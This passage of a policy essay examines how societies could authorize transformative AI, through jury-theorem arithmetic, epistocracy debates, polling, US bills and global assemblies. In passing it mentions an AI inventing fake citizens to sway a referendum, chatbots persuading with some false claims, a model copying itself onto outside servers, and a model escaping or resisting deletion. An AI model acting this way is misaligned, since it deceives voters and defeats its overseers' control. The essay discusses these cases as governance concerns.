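| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

With millions of voters, the majority would practically always be right in the middle column and practically always wrong in the last, because the result depends on whether each voter's chance of being right is above or below 50 percent. With a new technology, there is no record of earlier answers to check which it is. A common misconception, such as the one about Taiwan's electricity, could easily push it below 50 percent.

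The theorem's other weak point is its assumption that voters judge independently. Suppose each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right in four campaigns out of five, but in the fifth a misleading story reaches everyone and lowers that chance to 40 percent. A large electorate will be right in the first four campaigns and wrong in the fifth, or 80 percent of the time, even though the theorem seems to imply near-certainty when applied to the average chance of 52 percent. Adding voters won't raise that 80 percent, because they will hear the same story.

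Copying has a similar effect. If 1,001 voters get their opinions from eleven commentators, each with 91 followers, there are only eleven independent votes. If each commentator is right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 53 percent of the time, instead of the 74 percent expected if all 1,001 voters judged independently with the same accuracy.

But if the commentators are right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 92 percent of the time, which is much better than when everyone thought for themselves. The philosopher David Estlund argued in 1994 that, for roughly this reason, following opinion leaders need not ruin the theorem's result. Lupia's shortcuts can therefore make an electorate wiser, as long as people choose good sources and don't all choose the same one.

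The theorem is much less useful when people disagree about values. Whether Zwentendorf would have had a serious accident by now is a factual question, even though nobody can answer it, but whether cheaper electricity was worth a small risk of an accident depends on how much people care about cheap electricity and about safety. If 51 percent of Austrians had cared more about the electricity, it would make little sense to say each of them had a 51 percent chance of being right, because the vote would only have counted how many people had each preference. Some philosophers think there are correct answers about values too, but there is no agreed way to check whether voters find them more than half the time.

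Most votes on technology mix questions of fact with questions of value. A society could separate them by asking experts how likely an accident is and voters how much risk is acceptable. Taiwan's 2025 referendum question came close, but it let the regulator decide what counted as a safety concern, which is partly a question of value.

### A right to a competent electorate

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a right not to be subject to decisions made by incompetent voters. He compares electorates to juries. If the jurors in a murder trial ignore the evidence, or convict because they dislike the defendant, it would be wrong to punish the defendant based on their verdict, even if it happened to be correct. Electorates also make high-stakes decisions and impose them by force on people who can't easily escape. Brennan concludes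 that electorates have to meet a similar standard, and that it is unjust to take away someone's property or freedom, or to seriously damage their prospects, through an incompetent decision.

A permanent change to society would affect people's prospects, so on this principle an uninformed majority shouldn't impose one. Like a capacity test, the principle applies to each decision separately, so an electorate might be fit to decide on a new stadium but not on a gene drive.

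Brennan goes further and defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. For example, citizens might have to pass a test of basic political knowledge before they could vote. Until the 1960s, officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, but Brennan argues that past abuse doesn't show that a fair test is impossible.

Estlund's main reply, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), is that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule. Your neighbour's knowledge of nutrition doesn't entitle her to decide what you eat. Estlund thinks power over others needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and they could reasonably reject any particular list of the wise. Even a fair test might favour groups who share a bias that nobody has noticed. If mostly wealthy people passed, for instance, the electorate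 might understand reactors better but know less about what it is like to live near one.

Brennan can answer that the competence principle only disqualifies incompetent decision-makers and doesn't put anyone in charge, just as removing a bad juror doesn't give the judge a right to rule. He can also point out that giving everyone a vote lets the majority rule over the rest, which needs justifying too. This seems a fair defense of the principle against Estlund, but not of epistocracy, which does put particular people in charge.

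The political theorist Hélène Landemore questions whether a smaller, better-educated electorate would make better decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a group's intelligence depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able they are. She draws on a mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which problem-solvers take turns improving on one another's solutions. Under certain conditions, a random group does better than a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals think alike and get stuck on the same solution.

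The model depends on people recognizing a better solution when someone shows it to them, which is doubtful for a technology whose effects lie decades away. It also fits a meeting better than a ballot, because voters choosing between two options can't add ideas to either. Landemore's argument therefore supports involving many kinds of people in designing the proposal more than it supports trusting the result of the vote. She also relies on diverse voters' mistakes cancelling out, which won't happen if the same story has misled nearly everyone.

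Brennan's principle is most convincing as a reason not to treat an uninformed yes vote as permission for something irreversible. It gives less support to letting a few well-informed people approve it instead, because they may not know what a gene drive will do either. The principle could also count against an uninformed no vote, since refusing a malaria treatment damages the prospects of people who will catch malaria. But a later, better-informed electorate can reverse the refusal, though too late for people who have died in the meantime.

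### Campaigns written by machines

AI could make referendums much more common. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) argues that AI lowers the cost of drafting a law, collecting signatures and persuading voters. A residents' group that can't afford a lawyer could produce a competent proposal about a local data center, but a company could just as easily produce one every year until voters accepted one.

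Altman, a political scientist who regards citizens' initiatives as valuable safety valves, imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system drafts a harsh immigration measure and runs the campaign for it. The system invents mothers, soldiers and factory workers who argue for the measure in local dialects across thousands of online forums, and it passes with 58 percent of the vote. This fictional case shows how such a campaign could damage the shortcuts that voters rely on. Voters can learn something about a proposal from their neighbours' support for it, but they are misled if an AI has invented those neighbours.

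AI systems can also persuade people without pretending to be anyone. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people discussed politics with a chatbot that argued for one side. Conversations about a proposal to legalize psychedelics substantially changed Massachusetts residents' views of it. The chatbots mostly relied on facts and evidence, though some of their claims were false. The experiments had no opponent trying to win people back, so the effects in a real campaign might be smaller.

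Voters who hear good arguments may well become better informed, but the jury theorem may not hold if many of them hear those arguments from the same system. If all 1,001 voters ask one chatbot and follow its advice, the majority will be right as often as the chatbot is. A chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time would do better than a majority of independent voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, at least until the electorate reached several thousand. But when the chatbot was wrong, every voter would be wrong too, and the landslide would look like strong evidence that they were right.

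Altman proposes watermarks on AI-generated material, AI platforms that serve the public interest, and independent audits. Watermarks could expose the invented neighbours, and auditors could check whether a chatbot favours one side. Neither would make voters' mistakes independent again if most voters kept asking the same chatbot, even an impartial one. Consulting several systems from different developers would help, but those systems learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

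## Who could authorize transformative AI

Voters have limited data centers in dozens of American communities, but no country has held a vote on whether anyone should build transformative AI. The companies that want to build it mostly decide for themselves whether to do so, although the US government has begun to influence them in ways that are hard to define.

### Who decides now

Most of the leading developers are American. California passed a law in 2025 that makes the largest ones publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York soon passed a similar one. Neither law requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

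The federal government's role is less clear. A presidential order in June let national security agencies examine some new models before release, but only if the company agreed, and gave them no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A month later, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which organizations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Officials finished a voluntary testing framework in August but kept it secret, CBS News reported in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result "de facto" licensing and says it is unclear which models it covers.

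On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies promised to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

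Authorization is a decision by a body with recognized authority, and probably nobody in Washington has made one. If officials control who gets a model but deny approving it, nobody has taken responsibility for the decision. Citizens also can't challenge the criteria if they can't read them. The Commerce Department's testing center is supposed to be independent, but the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

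### Two conditions for building superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, proposed a much stricter arrangement in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept under control, and until developing it has "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

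The statement defines neither condition. Nobody has specified how many scientists would have to agree, whether people who work for AI companies would count, which country's public has to buy in, how large a majority is "strong", or who would check. The organizers of the 2015 summit on genome editing left similar gaps when they asked for "broad societal consensus", and later official reports mostly dropped the requirement. A one-sentence statement can hardly settle all this, and a longer one would probably have attracted fewer signatures. But someone will have to settle these questions before public buy-in can count as authorization.

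The prohibition also must not end before both conditions are met, but the signatories haven't promised to end it then. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes the proposal as simply a demand for adequate safety measures. His description leaves out the requirement for public support. Under the statement's wording, even a perfectly safe superintelligence would stay prohibited if most people didn't want it.

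The word "superintelligence" is ambiguous. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the accord uses it to refer broadly to AI. Someone who supports "super intelligence" in that sense may be thinking of a better chatbot, and may not have consented to anything more powerful. Transformative AI also might not be superintelligent. A system that did most office work about as well as people do could change society enormously without falling under the proposed prohibition.

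### What the polling shows

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with the statement. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), researchers surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" that resembles the statement's definition. It mentioned that supporters expect enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. Their views on developing it were roughly as follows:

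| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous, according to the pollsters | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |

The widely quoted figure of 64 percent combines the top two rows, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows. One of these groups would refuse even a safe system, while the other might accept it. If the 30 percent who would refuse never changed their minds, support could reach at most 70 percent after scientists agreed that the technology was safe. That would pass a two-thirds rule but fail the 75 percent rule that Kyi and colleagues suggest for consent assemblies, so the outcome could depend on how "strong" is defined.

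Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for the "status quo of fast, unregulated development" at 5 percent. But "normal business processes" arguably describes the status quo too, and adding the people who chose that answer brings support to 16 percent. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone with an ambiguous view as an opponent. This exaggerates the opposition, though the poll does show that it is strong.

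Anthony Aguirre, who runs the institute, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were OK, and added, "We did". But the institute surveyed only Americans, who make up about 4 percent of the world's population. Questions about AI in general also get a milder response. In the same month, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults and found mixed opinions about AI's risks and benefits. The two surveys are compatible, since people can like a translation app and still not want AI that is smarter than everyone.

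If a future poll found 80 percent in favour of transformative AI, that would show public support but not yet consent. The respondents would have given a pollster their opinion without being told that their answer gave a company permission to do anything. They wouldn't know which system they were approving, who would build it, or how to change their answer later. Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls provide "only broad indicators" of how people may judge particular proposals.

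Opposition in a poll needs less interpretation than support does. Without consent, the default is not to go ahead, so a rough survey can be enough to show that permission is missing. Current polls show that it is missing for superhuman AI in the United States.

### Bans and licences

Congress could make the public's refusal legally binding or create a body with the authority to approve transformative AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, 2026), Senator John Kennedy has proposed a kill switch, and Senator Josh Hawley has proposed a safety bill. In September 2026, none of the three proposals had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other bills,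 all introduced by early December, that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who checks the models |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody may build superintelligence or systems with listed "precursor" traits | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, presumably |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organizations |
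| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models must meet government safety standards before release or internal use | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Developers undergo evaluation, but with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |

A ban normally lasts until a later Congress repeals it, so elected politicians would have to decide publicly to lift it. Under the licensing bills, officials would approve one model at a time, based on whether it was safe. These bills therefore address the statement's first condition and leave the second to ordinary elections. A regulator could approve twenty models that were each safe enough but together transformed society, without anyone having asked whether people wanted that.

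The bills also differ in the stage at which they would apply. MONITOR would require approval before release, but a company could still use an unreleased model for its own AI research, and that use may pose the largest risks. The SAFE draft covers internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which comes closest to a decision about the transformation as a whole. However, most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

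A ban also has drawbacks. If lawmakers list precursors too broadly, they will prohibit useful tools along with dangerous ones. A simple majority could also repeal the ban after one election, unless Congress required a larger majority for repeal, which is difficult to do by statute.

None of the three licensing bills would override stronger state laws. This is a change from July, when the original FRONTIER Act aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

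### What there is to disclose

Whoever authorizes transformative AI would need someone to explain what to expect, and the people best placed to do so disagree with the public. In August 2026, Anthropic polled its own staff and a sample of US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differ over how fast it will improve.

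The Forecasting Research Institute asked outsiders about a broader milestone, AI that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates, assuming this happens this century, of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction. The surveys don't contradict each other, since someone could expect a Nobel-level discovery in 2029 and the broader milestone in 2050. But Anthropic's staff and the panel would probably write very different consent forms.

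The staff may know about unreleased models that outsiders haven't seen. They also have a stake in the company, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to want to work there. An honest form would have to include both sets of expectations, who holds them, and what those people have to gain.

This makes it hard to apply the four abilities to the public. Understanding is the easiest to test. Bryson Gillette quizzed respondents on what AI can already do, and 24 percent scored high, 61 percent moderate and 15 percent low. Fewer than half answered correctly about whether AI can deceive people. Of the high scorers, 79 percent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the low scorers. The high scorers were also older and more educated, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. People's ratings of their own knowledge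 are a poor guide to what they know. Self-described advanced or expert respondents (46 percent) and low scorers (39 percent) were both among the likeliest to support unrestricted development.

The expectations gap matters most for appreciation. If Anthropic's staff are right, many adults resemble the woman with gangrene, who knew her surgeons' prognosis but didn't believe it. If the staff are wrong, they are the ones who fail to appreciate the situation. This is harder to judge than her case was, because her surgeons could examine her feet and nobody can yet observe what happens in 2030.

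The public's reasoning also looks imperfect. In the poll, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe, so at least 37 percent supported both. The two policies are incompatible, although a respondent might reasonably think either would be better than the present. Individuals have no trouble expressing a choice, but the public as a whole has no occasion to express one.

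Experts understand the systems better, but they don't easily pass every part of the test either. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent and continues to build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, explains such behaviour as a collective action problem, which seems more plausible than a failure of appreciation. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. Experts as a group also have trouble expressing a choice. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at everything. The survey shows no consensus that the technology is safe or that it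 is too dangerous.

### Whether anyone can refuse

A society's permission means little if its refusal would change nothing. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. On these estimates, an American referendum could postpone superintelligence but not prevent it. That would give Americans only a weak right to refuse, although the extra months could still be useful to safety researchers.

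They argue that countries could refuse together. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few firms make, so inspectors could track the chips. Under their proposed agreement, nobody could train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and anything above 10<sup>22</sup> would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much. They admit that the agreement would sacrifice some benefits, that it could help authoritarian governments in some ways, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

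Rivalry also raises Miller and Wertheimer's question of whether someone unfairly removed the alternatives. A company that tells the public "if we don't build it, our rivals will" is describing a real constraint, but its rivals can say the same about it. American voters who approve a race because they fear a Chinese victory may at least be knowingly choosing the lesser evil. Voters in Kenya don't have even that choice, because the competing developers are in other countries.

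### Three claims that permission already exists

The public has not agreed to transformative AI just by using AI products, though some people think it has. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users in June and that Google's Gemini and Meta AI had roughly as many each. Even if no one used more than one of these, that would be about three billion people, well under half of humanity. And someone who asks a chatbot to fix a cover letter has agreed only to the terms of service for a writing tool.

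The poll supports this. 46 percent of respondents used AI tools at least weekly, and 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never or only after someone had shown it to be safe, so at least 10 percent were in both groups. Many customers knowingly pay for the next model, but paying for something doesn't give its maker permission to change the lives of people who never bought it. Some customers also have little choice because their employers require them to use AI.

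A better argument is that elected governments have authority and have let development go ahead. As Christiano's theory explains, citizens can be bound by decisions they voted against. But Congress has made almost no decisions about AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. In a free country people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so companies don't need authorization to write software. But it is a large step from this to saying that lawmakers have authorized an irreversible transformation they have never voted on. An agreement with the president is closer to a decision, but it is voluntary, and foreigners can't vote for the president.

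The last argument is that the benefits are so large that nobody needs to ask. Barnett and Bostrom give the strongest reasons for valuing speed, and medicine offers a precedent: doctors may treat an unconscious patient first and ask later if the patient will die without immediate treatment. The public, however, can be asked beforehand. In the poll, 58 percent considered the end of disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so at least 22 percent accepted this reason but still withheld permission, wanting either to wait for proof of safety or never to build it. Asking also needn't delay the work much, because researchers could continue with the reversible parts in the meantime.

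### Asking the whole world

AI companies have experimented with public input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas it was less biased than a model that followed Anthropic's own principles. In 2025 an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. OpenAI, with Landemore as an adviser, paid ten teams in 2023 to design ways of consulting the public. Like Meta's community forums, these projects were mostly about how AI should behave and what people want from it. None of the companies promised to stop building anything if people objected. A small internal team at Anthropic, with some outside experts, wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026.

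Landemore wants the companies to go much further. Her plan has three stages:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Several models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution for AI.
2. People from around the world would discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
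3. Over several years, countries would hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly would then ratify, change or replace the draft.

The order of the stages is sensible if time is short, because the earlier ones would provide something to rely on even if the later ones never happened. The question about what people want AI to do includes the words "if anything", so people could in principle refuse.

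A consultation through chatbots would miss many of the people most likely to refuse, though. In the American poll, 27 percent of those who opposed superhuman AI entirely or wanted it only once it was safe had never used AI tools. These non-users make up about one adult in six. The models that write the summary also lean toward particular values. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with people in 88 countries and found that some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. Using several models would leave a record of where their summaries differ, but a handful of companies would still control all the models.

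Landemore accepts that the first draft of the constitution would have limited legitimacy. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected them instead of throwing them out. This is a good defence of an imperfect constitution when people can change the outcome later, but it fails for a permanent step, because the people who were left out would have no chance to correct it. She also compares the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained weight over decades, a slow process if superintelligence might arrive within a few years.

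### A global assembly to set the pace

In September 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, proposed a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments. Eleven days earlier, Amodei had called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk had quickly agreed. Landemore and Tang think the race will continue anyway because neither Washington nor Beijing wants to be first to slow down.

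They compare the race to a stag hunt. Hunters who work together can catch a stag that feeds everyone, but if one leaves to chase a hare, the others go hungry. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If *q* is the probability that the other country keeps to the slowdown, slowing down is worth 10*q* on average, so it is the better choice when *q* is above 0.4. A trustworthy inspector who raised *q* from 0.3 to 0.5 could therefore end the race without threatening anyone.

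The argument depends on what a lead is worth. If racing while the other country slows down is worth 12 because the lead would be decisive, racing is better whatever the other does, and a country will keep racing even if it feels sure its rival has stopped. Landemore and Tang believe that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Reassurance could work if governments came to believe this too, but otherwise only penalties would work.

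Landemore and Tang say that reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who could help with verification. But the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to rely on the evaluators' reports. An assembly that belonged to neither side might be more credible, but its members couldn't see inside a data center, so their assurances would be only as reliable as the inspectors' reports. Members would also need to be free to speak, which is hard to guarantee for those who return home to an authoritarian state.

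### What an assembly should decide

Citizens' assemblies are much better at deciding what a society values, and how much risk it should accept to get it, than at investigating incidents. If a model copied itself onto outside servers, an assembly of a thousand randomly chosen people would need weeks to meet and would lack the technical knowledge to find out what happened. Sharing the details with them could also help attackers. Decisions about values and acceptable risk suit an assembly better because they take time anyway and don't require anyone to read code.

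Assemblies could help in emergencies by setting limits in advance on what officials may do. An assembly might decide that officials may shut down a company's computers for up to two weeks without a court order, but may never read users' private messages to look for a culprit. The officials could then act within minutes, and an assembly could later examine whether they had kept to the limits.

This division of labour leaves experts considerable power, because somebody has to decide whether a strange event counts as an emergency. An assembly might also set a limit that nobody can measure, such as a 1 percent chance of losing control, so it would need to ask the experts which limits they could check. If they said they couldn't check any, the assembly would have a reason not to authorize the next step.

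### Authorization in stages

If nobody can consent to the whole transformation because nobody can describe it, people might still authorize parts of it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list points in the development of an AI system where the people it affects could have a say. The earliest is whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Later ones include the choice of training data and of the goals that developers train the system to pursue. For transformative AI it also makes sense to sort the steps by how easily people could reverse them:

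| Step | How to reverse it |
|---|---|
| Train a more capable model | Delete it |
| Use it inside the company | Stop using it, and check what it built |
| Offer it to customers online | Withdraw it |
| Let it run hospitals or power grids | Rebuild the old systems and retrain the staff, over years |
| Publish it for anyone to download | Impossible once people have copies |

A society could let a regulator authorize the steps near the top and require a vote of parliament, or a referendum, for those near the bottom. Each permission could expire after a year unless someone renewed it, so before continuing, a company would have to show what had happened. People would be agreeing to something much closer to Miguel's supervised trial than to the complete transformation.

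The table makes the top rows look safer than they may be. Deleting a model doesn't erase what its developers learned by training it, and a sufficiently capable model might escape or resist deletion. Small risks also accumulate. If each of ten steps had an independent 3 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance that at least one would be is 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26 percent. A public that would accept 3 percent but not 26 percent should set a limit for the whole sequence and subtract each step's risk from it.

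Stages also work only if companies stop between them. If OpenAI waited six months for a renewal while a competitor abroad kept going, voters would feel pressure to approve whatever was proposed.

### Who could authorize for the world

A permanent step that affects everyone needs more than one country's approval. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, an executive council would make the decisions. It would start with only the United States and China, because a small council can act quickly and these two countries matter most. Other countries could join the agreement for benefits such as access to AI, and those that refused might face sanctions. But the United States and China have only about a fifth of the world's people, and the rest would have good reason to deny the council's authority, even though it would have power.

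The UN General Assembly includes nearly every country, but it gives Tuvalu the same vote as India, and many member governments never won a free election. A global citizens' assembly would represent individuals more fairly. An assembly of 1,000 people, allocated by population, would have about 40 American and 170 Chinese members. The US Senate seems very unlikely to let an assembly with 960 foreign members decide what American companies may build, and the Chinese leadership seems no more likely to accept such an assembly's authority over Chinese companies.

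The public may be less attached to national control than politicians are. When Bryson Gillette asked Americans who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, international scientific organizations and national regulators were among the most popular answers, ahead of technology companies. Scientific organizations can judge whether the statement's first condition is met, but they have no special claim to judge the second.

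These bodies could also share the work. A global assembly could propose how much risk is acceptable, national parliaments could adopt the limit, and inspectors from several countries could check whether developers kept to it. If parliaments representing most of the world's people agreed, that would be a far better authorization than anything that exists today, but people in countries whose parliaments voted no still wouldn't have consented.

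Halting the development of superintelligence requires less authority than going ahead with it. If the United States and China halted it together, they would impose a real loss on people elsewhere who might have benefited, especially those already ill, but a later, more representative body could lift the halt. If the two governments decided to build it, people in Nigeria or Indonesia would have to live with the result permanently, regardless of their own parliaments' views.
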